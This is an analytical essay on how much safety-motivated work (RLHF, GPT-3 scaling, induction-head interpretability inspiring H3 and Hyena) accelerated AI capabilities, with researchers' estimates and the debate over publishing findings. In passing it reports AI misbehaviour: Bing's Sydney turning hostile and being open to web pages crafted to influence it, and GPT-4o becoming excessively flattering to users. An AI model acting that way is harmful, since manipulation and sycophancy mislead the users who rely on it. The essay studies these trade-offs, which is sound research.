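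Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

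### What the training added

Before any of this training, a model can have the knowledge to answer a question and still produce a response that a customer would not want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert was still revising in November 2026, gives an example. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a large model from Meta correctly supplies George W. Bush, but then continues with rambling text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar.

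Much of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 came from making abilities GPT-3 already had easier to use. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-3 could also answer one of their questions about a piece of code about half the time. InstructGPT answered such questions reliably, although code made up very little of its training data. A skilled user could have got some of the same results from GPT-3, but most people lack that skill, and a chatbot that required it would be hard to sell.

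InstructGPT learned from demonstrations as well as RLHF, so the famous comparison between the small InstructGPT and the large GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of RLHF. In a fairer test against a model of equal size trained only on the demonstrations, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. This is a clear advantage, but InstructGPT had also received much more human data. Christiano later compared two of OpenAI's commercial models, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, and judged the difference real but modest.

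The method also took little computing power. The final RLHF run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They published this eight months before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI's own safety team had already measured the commercial value that worried Habryka.

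After RLHF, however, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. Safety researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and they want to keep it low because developers may refuse to use a safety method that makes their models worse. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning. With this change the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but it still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the drift penalty instead did not work as well. GPT-4's exam results barely changed after RLHF, which suggests that OpenAI had mostly eliminated the tax by 2023, though RLHF still brought little gain.

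These benchmarks did not measure most of what customers wanted. Only about 18% of their requests were for classification or question answering, which are easy to score automatically, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The capability spillover from RLHF was therefore large if following instructions counts as a general capability, but small and at first negative if only reasoning and knowledge count.

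The safety gains were uneven as well. InstructGPT, the first widely used product of this research, made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required sticking to a given text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less without that request, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when a user asked for toxic text. Tests for social bias showed no improvement. Some of this was by design, since contractors were instructed during training to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and the model did some things it should have refused.

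### Descendants

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said he thought John Schulman's team had built it, and described Schulman as a reinforcement learning specialist who would have turned to language models even without RLHF. Schulman's career shows how hard it can be to separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers. He was lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, but he also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the InstructGPT paper.

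Researchers soon simplified the method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes reinforcement learning on large language models as a major practical challenge and offers a way to learn from preferences without it. It rearranges the formula for the best possible model so that differences in reward can be calculated from the model's probabilities. In the example above, the tuned model raised A from 20% to 65% and cut B from 80% to 35%. The difference between the logarithms of these two ratios, multiplied by β, is 0.5 × (1.18 + 0.82) = 1, which is the gap between the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore uses the language model's probabilities in place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. It keeps the pull towards the starting model but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement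 learning.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the reinforcement learning. PPO normally needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward, which it compares with the reward each answer actually gets. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, this network was as large as the language model. GRPO removes it by having the model answer the same prompt several times and comparing each answer's reward with the average for the group. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training then makes the correct attempts more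 likely.

A computer can check the answer in this example, so nobody has to express a preference. Lambert calls this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In his history, an open model called Tülu 3 introduced it to instruction-following models, and DeepSeek's R1 scaled it up for reasoning. Reasoning models are the clearest case in which reinforcement learning has raised general capabilities, so it matters how much of their training comes from the safety work.

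| Part of RLHF | Where it came from | In training on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's comparisons | Preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017 | Not needed |
| Reward model | Older work on ranking and on learning from trainers; Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep networks | An automatic checker takes its place |
| Drift penalty | Work by Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue | Optional |
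| Reinforcement learning algorithm | General research, including PPO | Kept, often as GRPO |
| Reinforcement learning on a large pretrained language model | Largely OpenAI's safety-motivated teams, from 2019 | Kept |

Training on checkable answers leaves out the parts of RLHF that are specific to human preferences. Training on an automatic score also has its own history. Ziegler and colleagues recounted that researchers had been using reinforcement learning since at least 2015 to improve translations and summaries, rewarding a program for how closely its text matched a human version. *Direct Preference Optimization* likewise describes RLHF for language models as combining two lines of research, one that used reinforcement learning to train language models for various goals and another that learned from human preferences. Training on checkable answers continues the first line and could in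 principle have developed directly from it.

However, the earlier experiments mostly used much smaller models. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI's safety-motivated teams built the infrastructure for running reinforcement learning on large ones and learned how to keep the training stable. This know-how probably helped the people who later trained reasoning models, some of whom worked at the same company. But a shared algorithm is weak evidence of this, since PPO was available to everyone, and proof would require records of which code and lessons the later teams reused. The case for spillover from RLHF is therefore strong for chatbots and much more speculative for reasoning. (Rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and using AI feedback in place of people's, have separate histories.)

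Preference learning is still part of how current models are trained. Lambert divides post-training, the training that follows pretraining, into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers, preference tuning adjusts it to what people like, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves it on tasks such as maths and programming. RLHF is still the main method of preference tuning, which Lambert says mostly affects style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. In early 2023 RLHF attracted most of the interest in post-training, but by late 2026 it was one component among several. Companies keep many training details private, so outsiders cannot tell how much each stage contributes to a particular commercial model.

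## Whether preference learning would have arrived anyway, and how much time it saved

Safety researchers developed the version of preference learning that companies adopted, but companies might have ended up with something similar anyway. Even if RLHF would have taken much longer to arrive without safety researchers, the resulting delay to powerful AI could have been much shorter. For example, if RLHF had come two years late, but companies had found other ways to make their models sell in the meantime, powerful AI might be only a few weeks further off.

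In early 2023, in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate how many weeks ChatGPT had saved. Neither was very confident in his numbers, but they explained enough of their reasoning to show where they disagreed.

### From billions of dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka's definition of investment included internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept.

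Habryka also checked the figure by starting from total AI investment. He guessed that this investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depends on which products succeed. That half comes to $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of it. The investment total is the least certain part of this estimate. Another commenter calculated that $50 billion of new spending at one large company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when these companies employed only 100,000–200,000 people each. This commenter guessed that the big companies would spend about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups and other new organizations gives a total of $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7% of that.

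If AI progress is proportional to investment, an extra 2–5% of investment for one year adds 2–5% of a year's progress, or 1 to 2.6 weeks. If progress grows only with the square root of investment, the gain is about half as large. Christiano similarly guessed a gain of less than a week if the increase lasted for one year, and one or two weeks if it lasted longer. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

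Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, so each dollar would count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more drastically. For example, if the usual effect is six weeks but there is a 5% chance that it is two years, the average is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 104, or about 11 weeks, and nearly half of that comes from the unlikely two-year case.

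Both estimates also depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano thought that the public had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by three and a half months. If ChatGPT raised spending by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect, the earlier release added only about $3 billion in total. Christiano therefore preferred to ask how much earlier the spending had happened.

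These estimates are about ChatGPT, and they shouldn't be read as estimates for RLHF or for any one researcher.

| What we imagine removing | Delay, according to Christiano | Delay, according to Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT | Close to zero | At least half of the above, or 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | No estimate |

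The middle row is based on what each man said about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, and on the assumption that nobody else would have developed RLHF in time.

Christiano gave the last estimate in a footnote he added long after publishing the essay. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not one of the top ten. The few days are consistent with his guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during this period, since 0.2–0.4% of four years is three to six days. This assumes that a day saved in 2018 is still worth a day later. It would be worth more if early progress attracted money that sped up later progress, and less if the field would have caught up anyway.

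In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, faster progress later would make up between half and two-thirds of the lost time, leaving a delay of four to six months. He still thought slowing down would be good on balance, and that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done net harm, though he was unsure and glad that policy discussions had started.

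*What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who sides with Habryka, disputes this kind of reasoning. Safety researchers argued at various times for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time on the grounds that something else would limit progress later. But if they speed up every input, little is left to limit progress. The difficulty of making more chips was the most plausible remaining limit, but money has poured into chipmaking too, and AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The argument is a good reason to doubt that later progress would cancel most of an early gain. It doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the spending, since GPT-4 or a rival product might have set off the same boom.

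### Whether somebody else would have done it

Christiano told Patel that he had expected RLHF to happen at some point whoever worked on it, so his own contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". Laboratories that developed RLHF independently would be evidence for this, but more than two years after GPT-3, Habryka had found none. He also recalled, with some uncertainty, Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, people who wanted to build them would already be working on it. If Habryka remembered correctly, this argument failed, because RLHF turned out to be valuable and those people had mostly ignored it. Christiano still thought they would have taken it up once there was money in it.

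DeepMind built a chatbot, Sparrow, with RLHF, but according to *What just happened?* its leader was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy", but concluded that a real chatbot needed it. So RLHF reached OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic through a small group of people who had worked together.

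This group may have been the only one to see how useful RLHF would be, or its presence at all three companies may have kept others from trying, since a laboratory that already has an RLHF team has no reason to start a second one. Hassabis's doubts suggest that DeepMind would have been slower without Irving, but the team settled the question easily by trying RLHF and finding that it worked. The basic idea had been in academic papers for years, and RLHF took little computing power. Once companies had models as good as GPT-3 and wanted to sell them, a delay of a year or two without this group seems much more plausible than one of ten years.

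Christiano's main candidate for "somebody else" was John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

In 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. *What just happened?*, whose author joined OpenAI that year, recalls that Schulman presented it as an alignment project, on the theory that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers with safety motives joined him. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, and someone from the team described it as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman could probably have built something like ChatGPT without Christiano,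 but it is less clear that he could have done it as quickly without any safety-motivated colleagues.

The answer therefore depends on how many people we imagine removing. Suppose that five safety researchers could each have developed RLHF. If one had quit, the other four would have finished a month later, but if all five had quit, the rest of the world would have taken two years longer. Each of the five can truthfully say that quitting would have made only a month's difference, but adding up those five months greatly understates the two years they saved together. According to *What just happened?*, the period before ChatGPT was similar, because the people most likely to do the work if one safety researcher held back were other safety researchers, who were using the same excuse.

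Shares of credit can also add up to more than 100%, as they did with the two founders. If ChatGPT needed its underlying model, its training in conversation and its free website to succeed, each gets credit for all of its success. Habryka could therefore be right that RLHF deserves at least half the credit even if Christiano is right that the interface was essential.

Christiano conceded that safety research had gained less from the early start than he had hoped. He had wanted to get RLHF working so that researchers could move on to more ambitious methods such as debate. He had expected these to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. He acknowledged that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work better with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the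 value of his work.

### Supervised training as a substitute

If companies could have got the same results by training models to imitate good conversations, they would have lost little without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had been trained by imitation instead. Two episodes partly tested this idea.

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It trained the first by supervised learning, partly on the model's own answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained the second with a reward model and reinforcement learning, as it had done for InstructGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the second model was a real but modest improvement. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger jump from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another commenter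 had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, but thought on the day ChatGPT came out that it was clearly better.

The two models may have differed in more than their final training. OpenAI said it used the best data available whenever it trained a model, so the newer one may have had better data, along with other improvements. If so, reinforcement learning added less than the comparison suggests.

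However, the comparison also leaves out part of what preference learning added, because text-davinci-002 had learned from people's ratings too, though in a cruder way. A model trained to imitate every answer that reviewers rated as good enough learns to write a typical one, and nothing pushes it to do better. A reward model can keep giving higher scores to better answers, so training can continue to improve the language model. The modest difference between the two models is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning was replaceable, but much weaker evidence that companies could have managed without human ratings.

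The other episode began in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users soon found that the chatbot, internally named Sydney, could become hostile and erratic. Habryka had read speculation from outsiders that Microsoft had trained it on sample conversations without RLHF. If that was correct, he argued, Microsoft had used the next best method and ended up with an "economically unviable" product, which suggested that RLHF had mattered a lot.

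Outsiders did not know how Microsoft had trained Sydney, though. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggested that the company might have added an existing RLHF system to a newer model and found that this didn't work. Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in that it read search results, so users could publish web pages designed to influence it, and Microsoft later said that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. The training may simply have been poor. In the discussion with Habryka, somebody pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither had used RLHF. Habryka accepted that bad data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training would not fix the problem.

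These episodes are compatible if RLHF does more to prevent terrible answers than to improve ordinary ones, as another commenter suggested. Two chatbots might each have a million conversations a day, with one saying something outrageous in one conversation out of 1,000 and the other in one out of 100,000. Their average ratings would be nearly the same, but the first would create 1,000 potential scandals a day and the second ten. That difference would matter a great deal to developers of a product for the general public, but much less to someone who generates five answers and keeps the best one.

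Controlled comparisons are better evidence than either episode. People preferred a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. *What just happened?* cites this finding but mistakenly treats the larger model as having had supervised training, so the result doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of models of equal size separates them better. It clearly favoured RLHF, though the RLHF model used more human data.

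Companies' later choices also suggest that imitation was not a full substitute. They could have stopped at supervised training, which is simpler, but Lambert's textbook still describes RLHF as the main method of preference tuning in late 2026. Direct preference optimization removes the reinforcement learning but still needs people's comparisons. Without RLHF, companies would probably have had usable chatbots at about the same time, with more embarrassing failures and a strong incentive to find some way of learning from human judgements. A delay in AI progress of weeks therefore seems more likely than one of years.

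### Training the models themselves

Christiano thought critics had a stronger case against safety-motivated people who helped train large language models. He gave no example in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, but GPT-3 is the obvious one. Christiano pointed out that Google researchers working on ordinary language problems introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on pretraining it to generate text had nothing to do with alignment. Safety-motivated people became important later, when OpenAI decided to make these models much larger.

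Dario Amodei led that effort. *What just happened?* quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei told Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Amodei stated this safety purpose at the time, whereas the recollections in *Building Anthropic* came years later, so the work can reasonably be counted as safety-motivated, although *What just happened?* suggests that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Irving supported scaling up, recalling that the team had struggled to make models follow instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". By the same account, Christiano opposed the strategy internally.

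Amodei's team later trained GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. OpenAI also published its scaling laws paper, which showed competitors what they could gain by spending more. According to the retrospective, the paper persuaded many academics that AGI was plausible. The retrospective's author at first criticized Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back, but withdrew the criticism after seeing more evidence.

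Irving then joined DeepMind, where he argued for scaling. According to the retrospective, few people there were thinking seriously about AGI, and those who were believed that an AI system would need a body, such as a simulated one, to become generally intelligent. Irving argued that text already contained what people had learned from living in the world. He knew that OpenAI had built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and although he could not tell his new colleagues this, he urged them to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

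The claim that somebody else would soon have done the same is harder to defend for GPT-3 than for RLHF. Trying RLHF on an existing model is cheap, but training GPT-3 meant spending a great deal of money on an approach that most of the field did not yet believe in. Hao argues that only OpenAI could have set off such a race. *What just happened?* argues that this goes too far, because computing keeps getting cheaper and others would eventually have been able to afford the experiment. But if the next laboratory had been willing to spend only a quarter as much, and the cost of computing halved every two years, it would have reached the same scale four years later.

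Four years is probably too long, since Google had the money and OpenAI had other people who might have pushed for larger models, including Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who had led the work on the first GPT. It is also unclear how much safety motives contributed to the decision to scale up. But if those motives brought both large language models and powerful AI forward by even one year, the effect was three to six times as large as Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT.

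## What interpretability has contributed to better models

RLHF and GPT-3 came from safety-motivated people who were building systems. Interpretability researchers mostly study existing networks, so their work is more likely to advance capabilities by giving others ideas for better designs. In the best-documented case, the people who used the idea recorded its source.

### Induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, components called attention heads let the model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next, because "sat" followed "cat" the first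 time.

Two heads in different layers do this together. The first adds information to each token about the one before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When "cat" appears again, the second head attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a repeated string of random ones, so the model isn't just relying on word pairs it memorized in training.

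Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. This ability lets a user teach a model a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on, and most of the in-context learning appeared in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context learning changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

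They gave safety as their purpose, hoping that understanding how transformers work internally would help people fix current safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models.

### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

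x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i is the summary, y_i is the output, and the model learns A, B, C and D in training. The compute needed to train such a model grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 state-space models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two artificial tasks, chosen because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve versions of them accounts for most in-context learning. In the first, a special marker appears in a string of letters, and when it appears again the model has to recall what followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to answer "2". Two existing state-space designs did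 badly on these tasks, so the researchers built a new layer, H3, that could do both. They then trained larger models, with about 125 million parameters, on ordinary web text.

| Design | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
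| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Not applicable |

(Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

H3 combines two state-space models. One is a short memory that stores only the last few tokens, and the other is a long memory that can keep a token for the rest of the text. H3 also multiplies signals, which lets it compare tokens. In the example above, one part of the layer handles the letter a. When the model reads 2, the short memory contains a, so the multiplication passes the 2 into the long memory. When it reads 4, the short memory contains c, so the product is zero and this part of the layer stores nothing. At the end the model reads a again, and a final multiplication outputs the stored 2. The short memory does the same job as the first of the two heads in Olsson and colleagues'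 account, since both connect each token to the one before it.

Without attention layers, H3, which was designed around the recall tasks, closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. The new layer mattered much less in the result that attracted the most attention, in which a hybrid of H3 and attention beat the transformer by a full point. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces and attention beat the transformer by 0.8 points, even though Gated State Spaces had failed the recall tasks. Attention can already recall and compare tokens, so a second kind of layer that does the same presumably adds little.

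Fu and colleagues later trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Without being shown examples, the largest averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 55.5% and 54.6% for two transformers of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. The speed came from the state-space design and from code that used the hardware more efficiently, so interpretability contributed at most to some of the improvement in quality.

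Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalized H3. Its design, Hyena, alternates between a convolution, which adds up earlier inputs using weights that depend only on how far back each one is, and a gate, which multiplies the result by a signal computed from the current input. H3 is the special case with two rounds of these steps. The team tested Hyena on harder versions of the recall tasks and wrote that it had based its evaluation on recent mechanistic interpretability work. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% of associative recall questions right and H3 got 0.6%. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about these papers, quotes an acknowledgement by Hyena's developers that the work "would not have been possible without" research that included Olsson and colleagues' paper.

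At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training compute. At 125 million parameters the saving was close to zero, although that Hyena model was somewhat larger than the transformer. Hyena's replacement for attention was 100 times as fast as an optimized version of attention on 64,000 tokens and twice as fast on 8,000, but slower on short texts. In their language tests, Poli and colleagues used only models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial models of the time.

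### Whether the gain lasted

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, late 2023), from the same Stanford group, found that the gap with transformers remained. It compared 17 models trained on the same data. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. The transformer was more modern than the GPT-style model in the Hyena paper, which may be part of the reason Hyena no longer matched it.

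On average, 82% of the gap between convolution models and transformers came from tokens that a model could have predicted by recalling something earlier in the text, although these were only 6.4% of all tokens. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model 20 times its size. This was surprising because H3 and Hyena had both done almost perfectly on associative recall tests. Arora and colleagues explained that those tests had only one query per sequence, always in the same place, and a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Convolutions handle this inefficiently because their weights for each distance are fixed, whereas attention computes which tokens to connect from the input. When the researchers let a convolution model use attention only where a pair of words repeated, it closed 97.4% of the gap.

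So the artificial tasks helped find a weakness but were poor evidence that anyone had fixed it. Parts of the architecture lasted, as did the emphasis on recall. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a more successful state-space model, describes H3 as the basis of the best-known state-space architectures and simplifies it by merging two kinds of block into one. Some commercial models now use such designs. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in 2025, combine layers from a successor to Mamba with fewer attention layers. Outsiders often cannot tell which architectures the most capable models use.

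Interpretability's share of the credit shrinks at each step from Olsson and colleagues to Granite. H3 also drew on earlier state-space models and on an approximation of attention that takes less compute. Associative recall is also much older than induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace it to work on memory from 1969 and 1982, and machine learning researchers were testing networks on it in the 2010s. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to think that the task mattered for language models.

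Without the interpretability finding, somebody would probably soon have found another reason to work on recall. Arora and colleagues located the recall problem on real text by comparing which tokens different models predicted badly, which requires no knowledge of attention heads. The documents show that designers used the finding and that pure state-space models improved, but they give little reason to believe that the finding brought the improvement forward by more than a few months.

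### Other improvements credited to interpretability

The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts thinks the field gets too little credit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organized by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, he listed several improvements and said he could have made the list very long:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier.
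- Induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3 and a later design called BASED.
- Causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's internal steps match those of a simpler algorithm, improved steering, in which people change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity.
- The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens that give a network somewhere to store information, improved transformers for images.
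- Studies of attention, including tokens that attract a surprising amount of it, led to many basic improvements.

He also described how researchers had improved positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. The original scheme assigned each position a fixed code. Researchers studied what transformers had learned and found schemes that worked better on long texts and helped make today's very long prompts possible.

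Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, had been much more sceptical two years earlier. In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, he agreed that earlier papers had credited interpretability with capability advances, but said that none of these advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models, as far as he knew. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping once the networks get larger. Because so few of these advances last, he thought each case was very weak evidence, and that H3 should not change anybody's mind much in either direction. But he added that a single advance inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

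Part of this disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes any extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, even if it is informal and intuitive. By that standard, nearly every improvement in AI owes something to interpretability, since few engineers improve a system without studying it. Chan was talking about papers that explicitly credit interpretability. A reply in the same discussion listed positional encodings among the few structural changes that have survived scaling, along with residual connections, which let information skip layers. Positional encodings are therefore Potts's best answer to Chan, but only under Potts's broad definition.

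The examples on Potts's long list are also weak evidence of spillover from safety research. Better positional encodings came from general work on transformers, and Zeiler and Fergus's classifier came from work on image recognition. Causal abstraction is harder to classify because both safety researchers and others use it. The induction-head paper has the clearest safety purpose on the list, but its influence on leading models is doubtful. Counting only safety-motivated work leaves one well-documented case and perhaps a few others.

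Steering is a more direct route because it uses a tool from interpretability to change a model without a new architecture. Participants in the 2023 discussion pointed to two methods that add a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. An interpretability study of a network trained to play the board game Othello reportedly inspired one of them, inference-time intervention. The participants considered both methods alignment techniques, but a company could use the same approach to make a product more useful. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote in 2023 that using interpretability to assist RLHF would probably improve both capabilities and alignment, but he still thought it was important to try.

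Potts was blunter about safety than about capabilities, writing that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody examined the model's internal workings to find or solve the problem. This suggests that interpretability's ratio of safety gains to capability gains could be poor even though the capability gains are small.

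One participant in the 2023 discussion thought that whether interpretability research helps capabilities depends on the type of research. In this participant's view, any general discovery about networks from exploratory work, such as Anthropic's research on transformers, is likely to help capabilities, because capability improvements are easier to find and more people are looking for them. The participant thought that research on how models represent values has few uses outside alignment, and so recommended narrower research aimed at alignment. Others replied that exploratory work is supposed to be useful only once it gives a deep understanding of models, and that it may reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

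### Whether to publish such findings

H3 alarmed some people in AI safety, and their worries helped prompt a proposal about publication. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered three ways the field could advance capabilities. First, an attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, but they knew of no case where this had happened. Second, a finding might inspire capabilities work, and they knew of two papers that cited induction heads as a core motivation. Third, interpretability tools might help engineers develop models faster, for example by showing whether a network had learned a particular concept.

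They thought interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far might not predict its future effect. If better understanding helps alignment and capabilities about equally, the field may have done little for capabilities only because researchers don't yet understand much. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

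Hobbhahn and Chan proposed choosing the audience for each finding based on its potential to advance capabilities. Researchers would first share high-potential work with a few trusted people and organizations, and would publish low-potential work widely. Between these extremes, they could post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan considered basic insights into how networks function the riskiest, since they might lead to new architectures or training methods. They were less worried about methods for detecting what a network represents, and least worried about another example of something already known. They advised caution by default because nobody can take back a publication.

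Some of the people they consulted wanted to go further. One, identified only as Lucius, argued that aligning a language model probably requires understanding it well enough to hand-write a program as good as GPT-2, and that anyone with that understanding could also improve models enormously. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Nate Soares said that with ideal coordination he would create a large interpretability community that kept its research private.

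Others thought the proposal focused on the wrong problem. Nanda argued that researchers should usually avoid projects whose results would be harmful to publish, so choosing the right project matters more than choosing the right audience. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, also thought it was often better to avoid such work altogether. He added that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse, and that RLHF was a much more pressing concern. A contributor called Richard favoured publishing almost everything.

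A commenter argued that publishing is very good for relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding saves 100 interpretability researchers a month each and 10,000 capabilities researchers an hour each. The total savings are similar, at about 16,000 hours (assuming 160 working hours a month) and 10,000 hours, but interpretability work speeds up by a month and capabilities work by only an hour. The argument fails if a finding is about equally useful to both groups, as Lucius expected the most important ones to be.

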